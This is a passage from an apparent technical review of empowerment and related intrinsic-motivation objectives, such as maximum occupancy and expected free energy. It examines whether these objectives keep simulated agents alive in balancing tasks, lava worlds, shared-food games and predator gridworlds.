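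Jung and colleagues explain the results by saying that all three tasks are "survival-type scenarios", in which the natural goal coincides with the most empowered state. They give a counterexample in which the task is to hold the pole at an oblique angle. The motor is strong enough to hold it at 20 degrees from vertical, which takes about 3.4 Nm, but an empowerment-greedy agent would leave that position and go to the top. If "alive" meant staying near 20 degrees, the agent would soon count as dead. It would have a reason to stay only if the simulation made leaving irreversible, as it does for the bicycle's fall. Jung and colleagues reply that an oblique target is unnatural when nothing in the task singles it out, and that balancing upright is the least biased thing to do with a pendulum. This is a fair defence of empowerment as a default behaviour but a weaker defence of the survival claim,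 because real limits on survival, such as a tolerable range of body temperature, need not lie around the point of greatest influence.

### Learning the pendulum from scratch

In these runs the agent knew the equations of motion. Jung and colleagues also tested a pendulum agent that started without them and learned from its own attempts. It used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts an outcome and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Ten of these models, one for each combination of the five actions and two state variables, predicted changes in the pole's angle and speed. The program retrained the models every ten steps and returned the pole to its hanging position every 500.

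They compared the empowerment agent with RMAX, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also builds a model of its world and favours unexplored states. RMAX received the cost function for reaching the top and divided the states into a grid. The empowerment agent settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes. RMAX needed 23 episodes with the coarsest grid, and 60, 117 and 165 with finer ones. The empowerment agent first reached the top after about 250 steps, halfway through its first episode, while RMAX took more than ten times as long.

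Much of this difference probably comes from the models rather than from empowerment. A Gaussian process can generalise from a few observations to nearby states, whereas RMAX had to try every action in nearly every cell of its grid, so finer grids slowed it down. RMAX also had to learn the cost function. Jung and colleagues explain that Gaussian processes would have been unsuitable for this because the cost is the same everywhere except in a tiny region around the goal, and a Gaussian process would have predicted the same cost there with high confidence. A fairer test would have used the same learned model of the motion for both agents and given RMAX the cost function in advance.

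Jung and colleagues report that, after learning, the empowerment agent did somewhat worse than RMAX on the external cost, "about 56 versus 78". The figures are hard to interpret because no episode can total more than zero under the published cost function. If they are penalties without their minus signs, 56 is the better result, which contradicts the report that the empowerment agent did worse. RMAX would be expected to do better, since it optimises this cost and the empowerment agent ignores it.

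No mistake was permanent in this experiment, but an agent that learned to ride the bicycle in the same way would need somebody to pick it up after each fall.

### Why unstable positions score high

The 2011 experiments showed that empowerment peaks where a pole balances, but gave little mathematical explanation. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) provides that explanation by linking empowerment to sensitivity, which is how much a small action now changes the state later.

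They start from the path the machine would follow if the agent did nothing, and treat actions as small pushes away from that path. For small pushes the effect is close to proportional, so a matrix F of sensitivities turns the whole sequence of actions into a change in the final state. The matrix comes from multiplying together the effects of each time step. With Gaussian noise on the final reading, the channel from actions to outcome is one whose capacity engineers have long known how to calculate:

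C = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢ σᵢ), where the σᵢ add up to P

Each ρᵢ measures how strongly one independent combination of actions moves the final state, P is the total power available for the agent's actions, and σᵢ is the share given to combination i. The best division, known as water-filling, gives more power to the combinations with more effect. The calculation doesn't list action sequences, so it can use much finer time steps than the enumeration used in 2011.

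A pendulum shows why balance points score well under this formula. If a nudge sets an upright one-metre pole turning at 6 degrees per second, gravity amplifies the motion, and after half a second the pole is about 4.4 degrees from upright and moving at 15 degrees per second. If the pole is hanging when it gets the same nudge, gravity opposes the motion, and after half a second the pole is 1.9 degrees from its starting position and has almost stopped. The nudge has a much larger effect on the upright pole, so it is easier to identify from the outcome. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) makes the same point about a weakly driven pendulum, where the agent can controllably reach fewer states from the bottom than from the top.

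In dynamical systems theory, the Lyapunov exponent is a standard measure of how fast small differences grow over time. Tiomkin and colleagues show that if the agent acts for a single step and observes the result much later, their generalised form of empowerment leads to Lyapunov exponents restricted to the directions the agent can influence. They call these control Lyapunov exponents.

They then tested greedy controllers on simulated machines. With a torque limit of 1 Nm, a fifth of the earlier limit, and a horizon of half a second, the pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds and stayed there. It took about 10 seconds with two variants of the score, one based on the control Lyapunov exponent and the other on the effect of a single action on the whole later path. The controller also balanced a cart-pole, in which a force on a cart indirectly moves a pole hinged to it, and a double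 pendulum with its motor between the two links. The double pendulum has the same dimensions and torque limit as the acrobot, but its controller had no ready-made balancing action. This suggests that such an action was not the only reason the acrobot's handstand scored highly.

This explanation is awkward for the survival claim. The agent raises the pole to the top because small pushes have large effects there, but for the same reason the pole will fall if the agent stops correcting it, whereas a hanging pole needs no correction. In these simulations a fall sets the agent back only a few seconds. If a fall permanently broke the machine, letting the pole hang would be safer, but the agent could still prefer to keep it upright.

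Random disturbances complicate matters further. A gust that pushes the pole in the same way as the motor grows at the same rate as the motor's own push. In the simplest case, with one action and one outcome, let the action have power P, the gusts power W and the sensor noise power N, and let the dynamics multiply both pushes by F. The capacity is then

C = ½ ln[1 + F²P / (F²W + N)]

With P and N both equal to 1 and no gusts, raising F from 1 to 10 increases the capacity from 0.35 to 2.31 nats. If the gusts are as strong as the actions (W = 1), the same change raises it only from 0.20 to 0.34 nats. The unstable position still scores higher, but its advantage is about a fourteenth of what it was. Tiomkin and colleagues describe the noise in their pendulum's score as observation noise on the final state, which does not grow with instability. Their results, like those of 2011, are therefore most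 informative about machines that are not disturbed by gusts or other outside forces.

They also note that the method leads an agent only to very specific points, and that greedy empowerment is unlikely to control anything as complex as a humanoid robot. They expect better results from combining empowerment with task goals and a learned model.

### Neural estimates of empowerment

Both of these approaches calculate empowerment from a model of the motion. Other researchers have trained neural networks to estimate it from experience, which avoids listing every action sequence. The usual method trains a network to predict the agent's actions from their outcome. The more accurate the predictions can be, the more information the outcome carries about the actions. Imperfect predictions underestimate this information, so the method gives a lower bound on empowerment. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control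 through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) used such a bound to train controllers, with a dynamics model also learned from raw data.

A lower bound is useful for control only if it ranks states correctly. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) compared their own method with that of Karl and colleagues and an earlier one by Mohamed and Rezende. All three kept a ball near the middle of a box, where it has the most room to move. Only the new method consistently balanced a pendulum, even though the scores from Karl and colleagues' method were broadly similar to the analytical solution.

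Zhao and colleagues trained networks to translate states and action sequences into an internal code in which actions have a proportional effect on the final state. This let them use the capacity formula for Gaussian channels, as Tiomkin and colleagues do. An earlier paper, *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019), had used learned scores to swing up and balance a pendulum. Zhao and colleagues did this from images of 64 by 64 pixels, giving the network two consecutive frames so that it could infer the speed. On the cart-pole, their controller eventually performed about as well as controllers rewarded directly for keeping the pole upright. It also kept a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, standing through 200-step test episodes, while a hopper acting at random fell over.

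Zhao and colleagues used empowerment as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, so their controllers learned to maximise a discounted sum of future empowerment instead of acting greedily. Such an agent can accept low empowerment now to reach higher empowerment later, but it must also trade off a short, highly empowered life against a longer, less empowered one.

The same work includes an experiment on what it calls safety, in which an agent had to reach a goal through either a narrow tunnel or a wider one further away. The more weight the researchers gave empowerment relative to the goal, the more strongly the agent preferred the wider tunnel. But the walls only pushed the agent back, so the result shows a preference for room to move, not avoidance of death.

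*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) points out a further weakness in the learned estimates of Zhao and colleagues, which need enough examples of action sequences from the highly empowered regions. A pendulum that starts at the bottom provides no such examples until it first gets near the top.

### Results from 2026

Empowerment used alone has done less well in recent tests on harder machines. Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, used it as a baseline for a new objective. They started each machine hanging down and measured the height of its tip (or head, for the humanoid) during the last tenth of the run, on a scale from 0 for hanging to 1 for upright. The empowerment controller scored 0.9996 on the cart-pole but 0.54 on a double pendulum, 0.34 on a triple pendulum and 0.40 on a two-dimensional humanoid hung by its feet.

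The double pendulum result differs from the success of 2024, but this machine had its motor at the base, not between the links. According to Shah and Tiomkin, the controller swung the pendulum partway up and then settled into a lower position that was also a local peak of the score. A greedy agent stays at such a peak because leaving it would mean passing through lower scores.

*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) replaced the greedy rule with a planner that simulates many candidate action sequences, improves the best of them, carries out the first action and then plans again. Earlier controllers of this type, including that of Tiomkin and colleagues, measured sensitivity around the path the machine would take if left alone. Chung and colleagues measure it around the planned path, so the score depends on the agent's planned actions.

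They ran each of four planning algorithms ten times on each machine, always starting from the hanging position but with different random numbers. They measured success as the share of time after the initial swing-up that the pole spent within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of upright. The ranges below run from the worst planner to the best.

| | Empowerment alone | Empowerment plus task reward |
|---|---|---|
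| Pendulum | 23–59% | 78–100% |
| Cart-pole | 22–81% | 60–100% |
| Double pendulum | 0–3% | 0–86% |

The task reward gave a point only for each step within the target zone. Alone, it failed with every planner on every machine because the planners almost never found a sequence that reached the zone. Empowerment apparently guided the search towards the top, and the reward then kept the pole there. This supports using empowerment as an aid to a stated goal. The low figures in the left-hand column should be treated cautiously as evidence about survival, because none of these poles could die and a pole that stayed up at a slight lean would count as a failure.

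Chung and colleagues dropped the hopper so that it landed in a position where it had little control. Driven by empowerment alone, it got up into a crouch and stayed there. To the researchers' surprise, the crouch had higher empowerment than standing straight. An older empowerment controller could not stabilise the same robot.

Chung and colleagues found that the controller is highly sensitive to its settings, especially the planning horizon, and that a longer horizon does not always improve performance. This may be partly because the score relies on a linear approximation whose errors can grow with every step. The mathematical guarantee of survival requires a horizon longer than the time a doomed agent can delay its death, and assumes that the agent computes its score exactly. If the score is approximate, lengthening the horizon to foresee more distant deaths may make the agent worse at avoiding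 near ones.

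## Simulated worlds with lava, hunger and competing agents

Of the balancing machines, only the bicycle could fail permanently. Agents in game worlds can die in more ways: they can touch lava, run out of food or lose a gunfight. They can also rearrange their surroundings to make death less likely. Three studies from 2014 and 2016 put empowerment-maximising agents into such worlds. In all three, the agents knew the rules from the start, so the studies test whether the objective leads to survival when an agent can predict danger. They do not test how an agent would learn about danger.

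### Building next to lava

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) uses a small three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft. Each cell is empty or holds earth, lava or the agent. The agent has twelve actions. It can move in four directions, climbing onto a single block in its way. It can pick up or put down a block in any of six directions, carrying one at a time. It can also destroy the block it carries, or wait. If lava occupies any of the six cells next to it, the agent dies, and from then on its commands to move have no effect. It receives no penalty for dying.

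The agent rates each neighbouring state by its empowerment over 15 steps. Twelve actions give about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences of that length, too many to check, so Salge and colleagues estimated empowerment with a method they call sparse sampling. For each available action, the agent simulates the resulting state, tries 1,000 random 15-step sequences from there, and counts the different locations where they end. The world has no randomness, so the logarithm of that count estimates empowerment. The agent takes the action with the highest count and breaks ties at random.

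The estimate misses places that few sequences reach. If a share p of random sequences end at some location, the sample includes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability is 63 per cent if one sequence in 1,000 ends there, and 1 per cent if one in 100,000 does. The agent therefore prefers places it can reach by many routes, which Salge and colleagues count as an advantage because such places are harder to lose access to. The exact measure also does not account for how few of a state's action sequences avoid death. Sampling partly corrects this weakness, because a sampled score tends to fall as safe sequences become rarer.

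In the first lava experiment, a stream of lava divided a world of 5 × 6 × 5 cells, and each agent started on the smaller side. Nearly all agents built a bridge straight away. They usually took a block from one cell back from the stream, put it over the middle of the lava and walked across. They never touched the lava, and they usually left the blocks containing it in place. In the run that the paper illustrates, the agent had built its bridge within 50 turns.

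The agent compares only the states one action away, but it can complete a job that takes several actions because it scores each state using 1,000 random 15-step sequences. At the start, a few of these sequences happen to pick up a block, drop it on the stream and cross. Once the agent is holding a block, a sequence needs fewer lucky choices to reach the far side, so more of the 1,000 get there and the score rises. Putting the block down raises it again. Each action in the chain raises the score immediately, so the agent never needs to form a plan. This works only if the far side is within 15 steps and the sample reaches it at least occasionally.

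A later test shows how the sampling can fail. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, put an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. Crossing took four specific moves, and the horizon was ten steps. With at most 10,000 simulated moves per decision, an agent using random sampling headed for the bridge in 2 per cent of 100 runs. An improved search, which more often tries opening moves that have led to new places, raised this to 52 per cent. The agents sampled only about 75 sequences per action, compared with 1,000 in 2014, so the result doesn't cast doubt on the earlier bridges. Agents that missed the way across only had less room to move, but rising lava would have killed them.

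### Rising lava and the death count

In the second lava experiment, the lava spread every five turns. It started above ground in one corner of a world of 8 × 3 × 7 cells, and the agent started in another. An agent that did nothing would have died, because the lava would have covered the whole surface within about 45 turns. Salge and colleagues ran the world for 300 turns at a time, and no agent died in about 50 runs.

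Most agents survived by placing a block at the level of the lava and standing on it. Others dug a hole, closed it above their heads and hollowed out tunnels, taking care not to break through the ceiling. A third group stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. The starting position was always the same, and the differences came from random sampling.

For roughly the first ten turns, the agents barely reacted to the lava. Their horizon covered only three of its advances, so they could not foresee that it would flood the whole surface. This horizon was still long enough, because they could make an island in a few turns and could therefore escape until shortly before the lava would have killed them.

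Some islands were a single block. An agent stranded on one with nothing to build with can reach only one place alive. Its score stays above zero because it could still step off and die, and the count includes places beside the island where it would be dead. Counting these places did no visible harm here, probably because lava, like the bicycle's fall, leaves a doomed agent little choice of where it ends up.

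In another experiment, without lava, the agent could not climb. Its empowerment counted every cell it could dig down to, even though it could never have got out again. In practice it stayed on the surface. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed variant, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only the states from which the agent could return and so would exclude one-way drops.

No deaths in 50 runs is good evidence that these agents could survive in this world, although it is compatible with a true death rate of up to about 6 per cent per run. Salge and colleagues did not run an agent told to survive, so the experiment cannot show whether empowerment keeps an agent alive better or worse than an explicit instruction would. They consider it "safe to assume" that an agent punished for touching lava would avoid it too. They see breadth as the advantage of empowerment, since the same score also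 produces bridges and caves, and that seems right to me as a description of the design.

### Three agents and one food store

*Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (Guckelsberger and Polani, 2014) replaces lava with hunger. Three identical agents take turns at a shared store that holds at most 12 units of food. On its turn, an agent either eats 2 units or idles. A satisfied agent that doesn't eat becomes needy, and a needy agent that doesn't eat dies, so each agent has to eat at least every second round. All three start needy, and a run lasts eight rounds.

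The agents know these rules, but each can sense only its own condition and the amount of food left. To predict the food level, an agent has to assume how often the other two eat. In some runs it began by expecting greedy peers, which eat every round, and in others parsimonious peers, which eat half the time. When a prediction failed, the agent shifted its probabilities by 0.1, so the initial assumption lost influence only slowly.

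Guckelsberger and Polani measured scarcity against the 48 units of food that three agents would use if they ate in every round. At 25 per cent scarcity the store supplies 36 units over the run, and at 75 per cent it supplies only the 12 it starts with.

When food was not scarce, an agent that expected greedy peers and looked more than one round ahead ate whenever it could and preferred the store to be low. Plentiful food tends to fill the store whatever the agent does, which leaves the agent fewer distinct outcomes to choose between. Guckelsberger and Polani call this preference risk-seeking, because an agent that underestimates its peers' appetite may find the store empty. At 25 per cent scarcity, expecting greedy peers made agents prefer a full store. Agents that expected parsimonious peers ate freely until the store fell below a certain level, then began to save, and those with longer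 horizons began saving sooner. They had no instruction to ration food and could not communicate.

At 75 per cent scarcity, some agents were indifferent between survival and death. This happens, for example, when a needy agent looks one round ahead, expects greedy peers and finds six units in the store. If it eats, it expects the others to take the remaining four, leaving it satisfied but with an empty store. It will then become needy in the next round whatever it does, so that state has zero empowerment. If it idles, it dies, which also has zero empowerment. Because the options tie, the agent may choose not to eat. Guckelsberger and Polani call this behaviour "suicidal" and find it at this horizon whenever the store holds fewer than seven units.

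Looking further ahead made the problem worse. For agents that expected greedy peers, the best state had an empowerment of 1 bit with a four-round horizon and 0 bits with a six-round horizon, so at six rounds every state scored the same as death. For agents that expected parsimonious peers, the corresponding figures were 1.81 and 0.64 bits, so they still had a reason to eat. When an agent believes it will die whatever it does, a long horizon only removes the difference in empowerment between dying now and dying later. An agent told to live as long as possible would still eat, because eating delays death.

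Guckelsberger and Polani ran 21,600 simulations, 50 for each combination of settings. Survival over the full eight rounds hardly depended on what the agents assumed about each other. Survival dropped suddenly at 47 per cent scarcity, where the store starts with one meal and regrows too slowly for all three agents to get a first meal. But above 47 per cent, agents that expected restraint from the others survived the first four rounds much more often, and at 75 per cent all three were still alive at that point even with a one-round horizon.

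In the last case, restraint kept all three agents alive for four of the eight rounds. Twelve units make six meals, and three agents need all six to survive four rounds. The store was therefore empty halfway through, and all three must have starved in round five. A single agent could have lasted all eight rounds on four meals, but only if the other two had starved early.

An empowered agent can therefore cause its own starvation, because it treats eating and dying as equally good. It can also contribute to the starvation of others, because every meal comes out of the shared store and the score contains no term for anyone else's survival. If all three agents eat constantly, lives are at risk at any level of scarcity. Guckelsberger and Polani note that the death of its peers might even raise a survivor's empowerment, once the survivor has adjusted its predictions. They did not record which deaths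 followed from another agent's unnecessary meal, so it is unknown how much the agents contributed to each other's starvation.

They also ran no agent with an explicit survival goal, and compared the behaviour only with what they would expect of rational individuals. In a game this small, a program could have computed the longest possible lifetimes, which would have shown how many deaths were avoidable.

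### Game characters under fire

*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) uses empowerment to control a computer character that accompanies a human player through a dungeon. Characters can move, shoot or idle, and die when they run out of health points. The companion knows the rules and can predict the enemies, which always chase or shoot the nearest opponent. It cannot predict the player, so it considers everything the player might do. It looks two turns ahead.

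The companion maximises a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), its own empowerment (0.2) and its influence on what the player senses (0.3). The third term keeps it close enough to help. If it maximised only its own empowerment, it would stay in the middle of a room and avoid corridors, where it has fewer places to go.

When enemies threatened both characters but would only have wounded the player, the companion first dodged the shot aimed at itself, then killed the player's attacker and finally its own. When the player had one health point left, the companion let itself be killed to save the player. Its aversion to death could therefore be outweighed, depending on the weights the designers had set. Proposals for robots that protect a human's empowerment rely on a similar combination of self-preservation and protection.

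The companion sometimes fled from its own player, because it gave the possibility of the player shooting it as much weight as any other player action. Guckelsberger and colleagues judged this unnatural and added a trust rule, which makes the companion disregard player actions that would probably kill it. A second problem was that the companion ignored injuries. In many games a character with one health point left can do everything a healthy one can, so a wound does not lower its empowerment until it could die within the horizon. With a two-turn horizon, the companion would protect the player only once the player had one health point left.

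Their remedy was to have the companion predict that injury makes actions less reliable. In these predictions, a character with h of its maximum H health points succeeds in an action with probability h/H, and otherwise ends up where a default action, such as idling, would have left it. Each wound then lowers empowerment, so the companion reacts early. The change works, but the early warning comes from the designers' assumption about injury. The evidence is a few short staged scenes, with no death rates and no comparison with a character programmed to survive.

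### What hunger and competition add

A tilting bicycle quickly becomes harder to control, so its rider's empowerment reflects the danger. But if an agent low on energy can still do everything it could do when well fed, its empowerment will not fall until starvation comes within its horizon. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that adding energy to the state would make an empowerment maximiser forage and return to base like a living organism, because low energy makes the results of its actions less predictable. This depends on low energy having that effect on the agent's body, and Guckelsberger and colleagues had to write the same kind of link into their game by hand.

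Recording energy or health in the state can also backfire. *Scaling Empowered Agents* describes agents in Crafter, a survival game with hunger, thirst and enemies. The researchers left health, hunger and thirst out of the outcomes used to measure empowerment, because an agent that valued control over its health would also value being able to damage it. The agents still learned to dodge and kill enemies. The paper does compare them with an agent rewarded for every step it stayed alive, which learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting. It compares the kinds of behaviour each agent learned, not how long each one lived.

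An agent that gets hungry also dies if it does nothing, so it must keep returning to a source of food. In the gridworld of *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), for example, the agent must leave a safe home to eat while a predator is around. Balancing a pole that is already upright, by contrast, takes only small corrections and depends on nothing that runs out.

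When agents compete, each one's prospects depend on what it believes about the others. In the balancing tasks, better foresight generally meant knowing more about a machine that followed fixed laws. An agent with a longer horizon in the food game relied more on a guess about its peers, and a pessimistic guess could lead it to value every option at zero while there was still food in the store.

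## Experiments comparing empowerment with other reward-free objectives

The 2014 and 2016 studies of survival worlds did not compare empowerment with other objectives. Three other reward-free objectives also lead agents to avoid death in some worlds. One favours varied behaviour, one penalises departures from a preferred set of states, and one penalises unfamiliar observations. Researchers have tested the first two and empowerment in the same worlds.

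### The maximum occupancy principle

An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) tries to behave as variedly as possible for as long as possible. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state s as

V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ [ α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over all future steps t

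The first entropy is the uncertainty about which action the agent will take in state sₜ. The second is the uncertainty about which state that action will lead to. The weight α is positive and β is zero or more. In most of their experiments α is 1 and β is 0, so only the variety of the agent's actions counts. In a deterministic environment β makes no difference, because the result of each action is certain.

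Unlike empowerment, which measures what an agent could do, MOP measures what it actually does. They also treat noise differently. On the very slippery floor, where empowerment is zero, an MOP agent with β = 0 would receive the full 2 bits per step by trying all four exits equally often, and a positive β would also reward the sliding. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β, which penalises unpredictable results, would make MOP approximate empowerment.

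With α = 1 and β = 0, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to γ times the expected value of the next state. The agent therefore takes better actions more often but never rules out the others.

In these models a dead agent has only one action, doing nothing. Its entropy is zero at every later step, so death has a value of zero, the lowest possible because entropy is never negative. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as an implicit survival instinct.

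How strongly an MOP agent avoids death depends on how much variety it can have while alive. State 2 of the three-state world has one action that keeps the agent there and one that kills it. An empowerment-greedy agent always chooses the safe action. An MOP agent with γ = 0.99 would choose death about 3 per cent of the time and last about 30 steps on average, because the lethal action is its only source of variety. If state 2 had a second safe action, the value of living there would rise from about 3.4 nats to 69, and the chance of choosing death would fall to about one in 10³⁰. Under both MOP and empowerment, a safe cell with only one possible action has the same value as death. The discount factor also determines how an MOP agent weighs a short, varied life against a long, dull one, as it does for an agent that sums its empowerment.

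MOP requires a stricter model of death than empowerment does. Empowerment is zero if a dead agent's commands have no effect, whereas MOP with β = 0 also requires that the dead agent have no commands to choose between. If the model let a dead agent keep issuing nine useless commands, it could collect log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, at every step after its death and would have no reason to avoid dying. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a related change, subtracting the logarithm of the number of available actions from the score. This makes the best possible score zero everywhere, including in death, and the agent behaved like a random walker and soon died.

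### Expected free energy

Expected free energy comes from active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about the observations that their own model of the world treats as likely or preferred. It is a cost, so the agent tries to make it as small as possible. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives a standard way of dividing it:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

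Risk measures how far the agent's predicted probabilities of outcomes differ from its preferred ones. When an action's result is certain, the risk is −ln q, where q is the preferred probability of that result. The risk is 0.69 nats for q = 0.5 and 13.8 nats for q = 0.000001. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the agent's observations that would remain even if it knew the true state of the world. Kiefer cites a result by Friston and colleagues that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which all courses of action are equally risky.

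Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that a free-energy agent is equivalent to one given the goal of surviving when the environment is deterministic and the agent observes the full state and minimises a discounted sum of future costs over an infinite horizon.

- Every action has a certain result, so each step costs −ln q(s′), where s′ is the next state.
- Minimising the sum of these costs is the same as maximising the sum of ln q(s′). This is ordinary reinforcement learning with ln q(s′) as the reward.
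- Suppose the agent prefers all V living states equally, and gives death a much smaller probability ε. Each living step then earns −ln V and each dead step earns ln ε, which is much lower.
- Adding a constant to the reward of every step, including the dead ones, does not change the best policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't either. The two rewards can therefore become 1 for being alive and 0 for being dead.

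The third step is essential because an agent that preferred some living states to others would have goals besides survival. Adding a constant is harmless only because the sum continues after death.

In a deterministic environment, an agent of this kind gets the same total reward from every path on which it survives forever, whether it explores or stands still. Survival alone therefore doesn't determine how varied its behaviour will be.

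A second proof in the same paper shows that the best free-energy policy is deterministic apart from ties. A policy's expected free energy is a weighted average of the values for the individual actions, so an agent minimises it by always choosing the action with the lowest value. Kiefer objects that a fuller treatment of active inference also maximises the entropy of the agent's policy, so the agent would not always choose the same action in a given state. The proof therefore applies to the version that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested, not to active inference in general.

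### Agents with food, predators and poles

The main gridworld in the 2024 paper has four 5×5-cell rooms, each with food in one corner. An agent can move in eight directions or stay where it is. It uses one unit of energy per step, can store up to 100, and gains a fixed amount for each step spent at food. When its energy reaches zero, it can no longer move and stays in that state forever. The MOP agent planned using these rules and a discount factor of 0.99.

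Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the MOP agent with a survival agent that received a reward of 1 for each step it was alive and a tiny bonus for food. The survival agent acted at random 45 per cent of the time, the highest rate at which it still lived as long as the MOP agent. The MOP agent visited all four rooms, while the survival agent spent most of its time near one food source. A fully random walker starved early. When the MOP agent's energy was low, it went to the food with little or no variation in its route.

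This comparison shows that, for a given lifespan, an agent can get much more variety by choosing when to behave randomly than by doing so at a fixed rate. It cannot show that MOP is better at survival, because the researchers matched the agents' lifetimes. A survival agent without added randomness would live at least as long as any other, since it maximises lifespan.

In the world with a safe home and a predator (the "cat"), the MOP agent often led the cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while a survival agent with the same average lifetime went clockwise in up to 90 per cent of its circuits. The MOP agent ran from the cat when well fed, but risked being caught when close to starving.

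The third test was a cart-pole that "died" if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The survival agent kept the pole close to upright, while the MOP agent swung it from side to side, which the paper describes as dancing. In one variation, the motor sometimes failed when the cart was in the right half of the track. Agents with a positive β spent more time there even though they knew the risk, because the failures made the results of their actions less predictable. For some settings, this shortened their lives considerably.

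MOP also worked on a simulated four-legged robot, using a learned value function. The robot counted as dead if its torso touched the ground or rose too high. It learned to stay up, walk and sometimes jump. When the researchers added hunger and a food source, the robot went straight to the food and then made trips away from it.

### How the empowerment agent compared

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran empowerment agents in the four-room world and on the cart-pole. In the four-room world, the agent looked five steps ahead and moved to the neighbouring state with the highest score. It started in the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places, went to the food when its energy was low, and then alternated between the two. On the cart-pole, it stayed near the upright position and made constant small corrections. The researchers describe empowerment agents in general as moving to the most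 empowered state they can reach and staying there, which fits the cart-pole better than the four-room world.

The free-energy agents also showed little variety in their behaviour. In the gridworld, the agent stayed at the food, largely because the researchers had given it a slightly higher preference for that location than for any other. With equal preferences for all living states, it would only have been trying to survive, and would have chosen at random between equally safe actions. On the cart-pole, where the free-energy agent did have equal preferences, it behaved much like the survival agent.

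In the cart-pole experiment, the empowerment agent followed paths similar to those of the agent rewarded for survival, although it had no explicit instruction to avoid falling. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues present empowerment's small repertoire of behaviour as a drawback, but this result is encouraging for an agent that is supposed to keep itself alive. The similarity depends on the most empowered position also being far from both angles at which the pole fails.

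The gridworld also suited a short horizon. Food was only two diagonal moves from the centre of the room, so an agent looking five steps ahead could see both the threat of starvation and the way to avoid it. If the food had been ten moves away, then by the time starvation was within its five-step horizon, the agent could have had too little energy left to reach the food.

An earlier paper, *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023), also found that empowerment and free-energy agents kept to a small set of states and actions in a gridworld and a cart-pole. It adds little independent support, because it is by two of the same researchers and uses the same kinds of task.

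### When the agent cannot see whether there is food

All the agents in the 2024 experiments could see the full state of their world. Kiefer points out that this puts active inference at a disadvantage, because the ambiguity term then does nothing and the theory was designed for agents that have to infer what they cannot see. He also notes that setting β to zero reduces MOP to action entropy alone. (Separately, he argues that a physically realistic death ought to attract an entropy maximiser.)

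Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, dealt with the first objection by letting the agent see whether a source has food only when it is standing on it. Their world is a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. When the agent is not on a source, it keeps a probability that the source has food and updates it with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. At each step, a full source has an 80 per cent chance of staying full, and an empty one has a 20 per cent chance of refilling. The agent can store 30 units of energy, uses one per step and gains 15 from food.

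The active-inference agent gave all living states the same preference and chose its actions partly at random. Its probability of taking an action was proportional to exp(−d × G), where G is the action's expected free energy and d is a setting. A low d makes behaviour erratic, and a high d makes the agent nearly always take the action with the lowest expected free energy. This randomness partly answers Kiefer's objection to the proof of determinism, because agents with a low d do not settle on a single action.

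The agent survived for an average of 539 steps (±60) at d = 0.5 and 4,883 steps (±381) at d = 10. The longest-lived agent spent 99.8 per cent of its time on one food source. An agent that never left a source would starve only if the source stayed empty for about 30 steps in a row, which under these settings would happen roughly once in 6,000 steps. Survival at d = 10 was therefore close to the limit for an agent that waits at one source.

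The MOP agent's lifespan was closest to that of the active-inference agent at d = 0.8, near the short end of the range. It therefore died much sooner than the most cautious agent. It also did much more with its time:

| | Active inference, d = 0.8 | MOP |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 3.8 | 13.3 |
| Time spent standing on a source | 41% | 26% |
| Time spent two or more steps from the nearest source | 22% | 42% |

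The MOP agent changed its behaviour at an energy of about 15. Above that level, it varied its actions and moved freely between the two food sources, but at or below it, the agent headed for food much more directly. The change may come at around this level because the sources are eight moves apart, so an agent with 15 units can reach either one and still wait several steps if it is empty. The active inference agent also varied its actions more at high energy, but d determined how varied they were at every level.

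The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, went to one food source and explored only the area around it. From there, the other source was beyond its horizon. A horizon of ten steps would have been enough, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged that it would take too much computation. Starvation came within the agent's horizon only when it had five units of energy or fewer. By then the other source was out of reach, so the agent could survive only if it was already near food that would refill in time.

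The analysis of lifespans focuses on MOP and active inference, and does not cover how the empowerment agent's survival changes with its horizon. The experiment shows that an empowerment agent with a short horizon stays close to one food source, but not whether one with a longer horizon would live longer or explore more.

### The price of death

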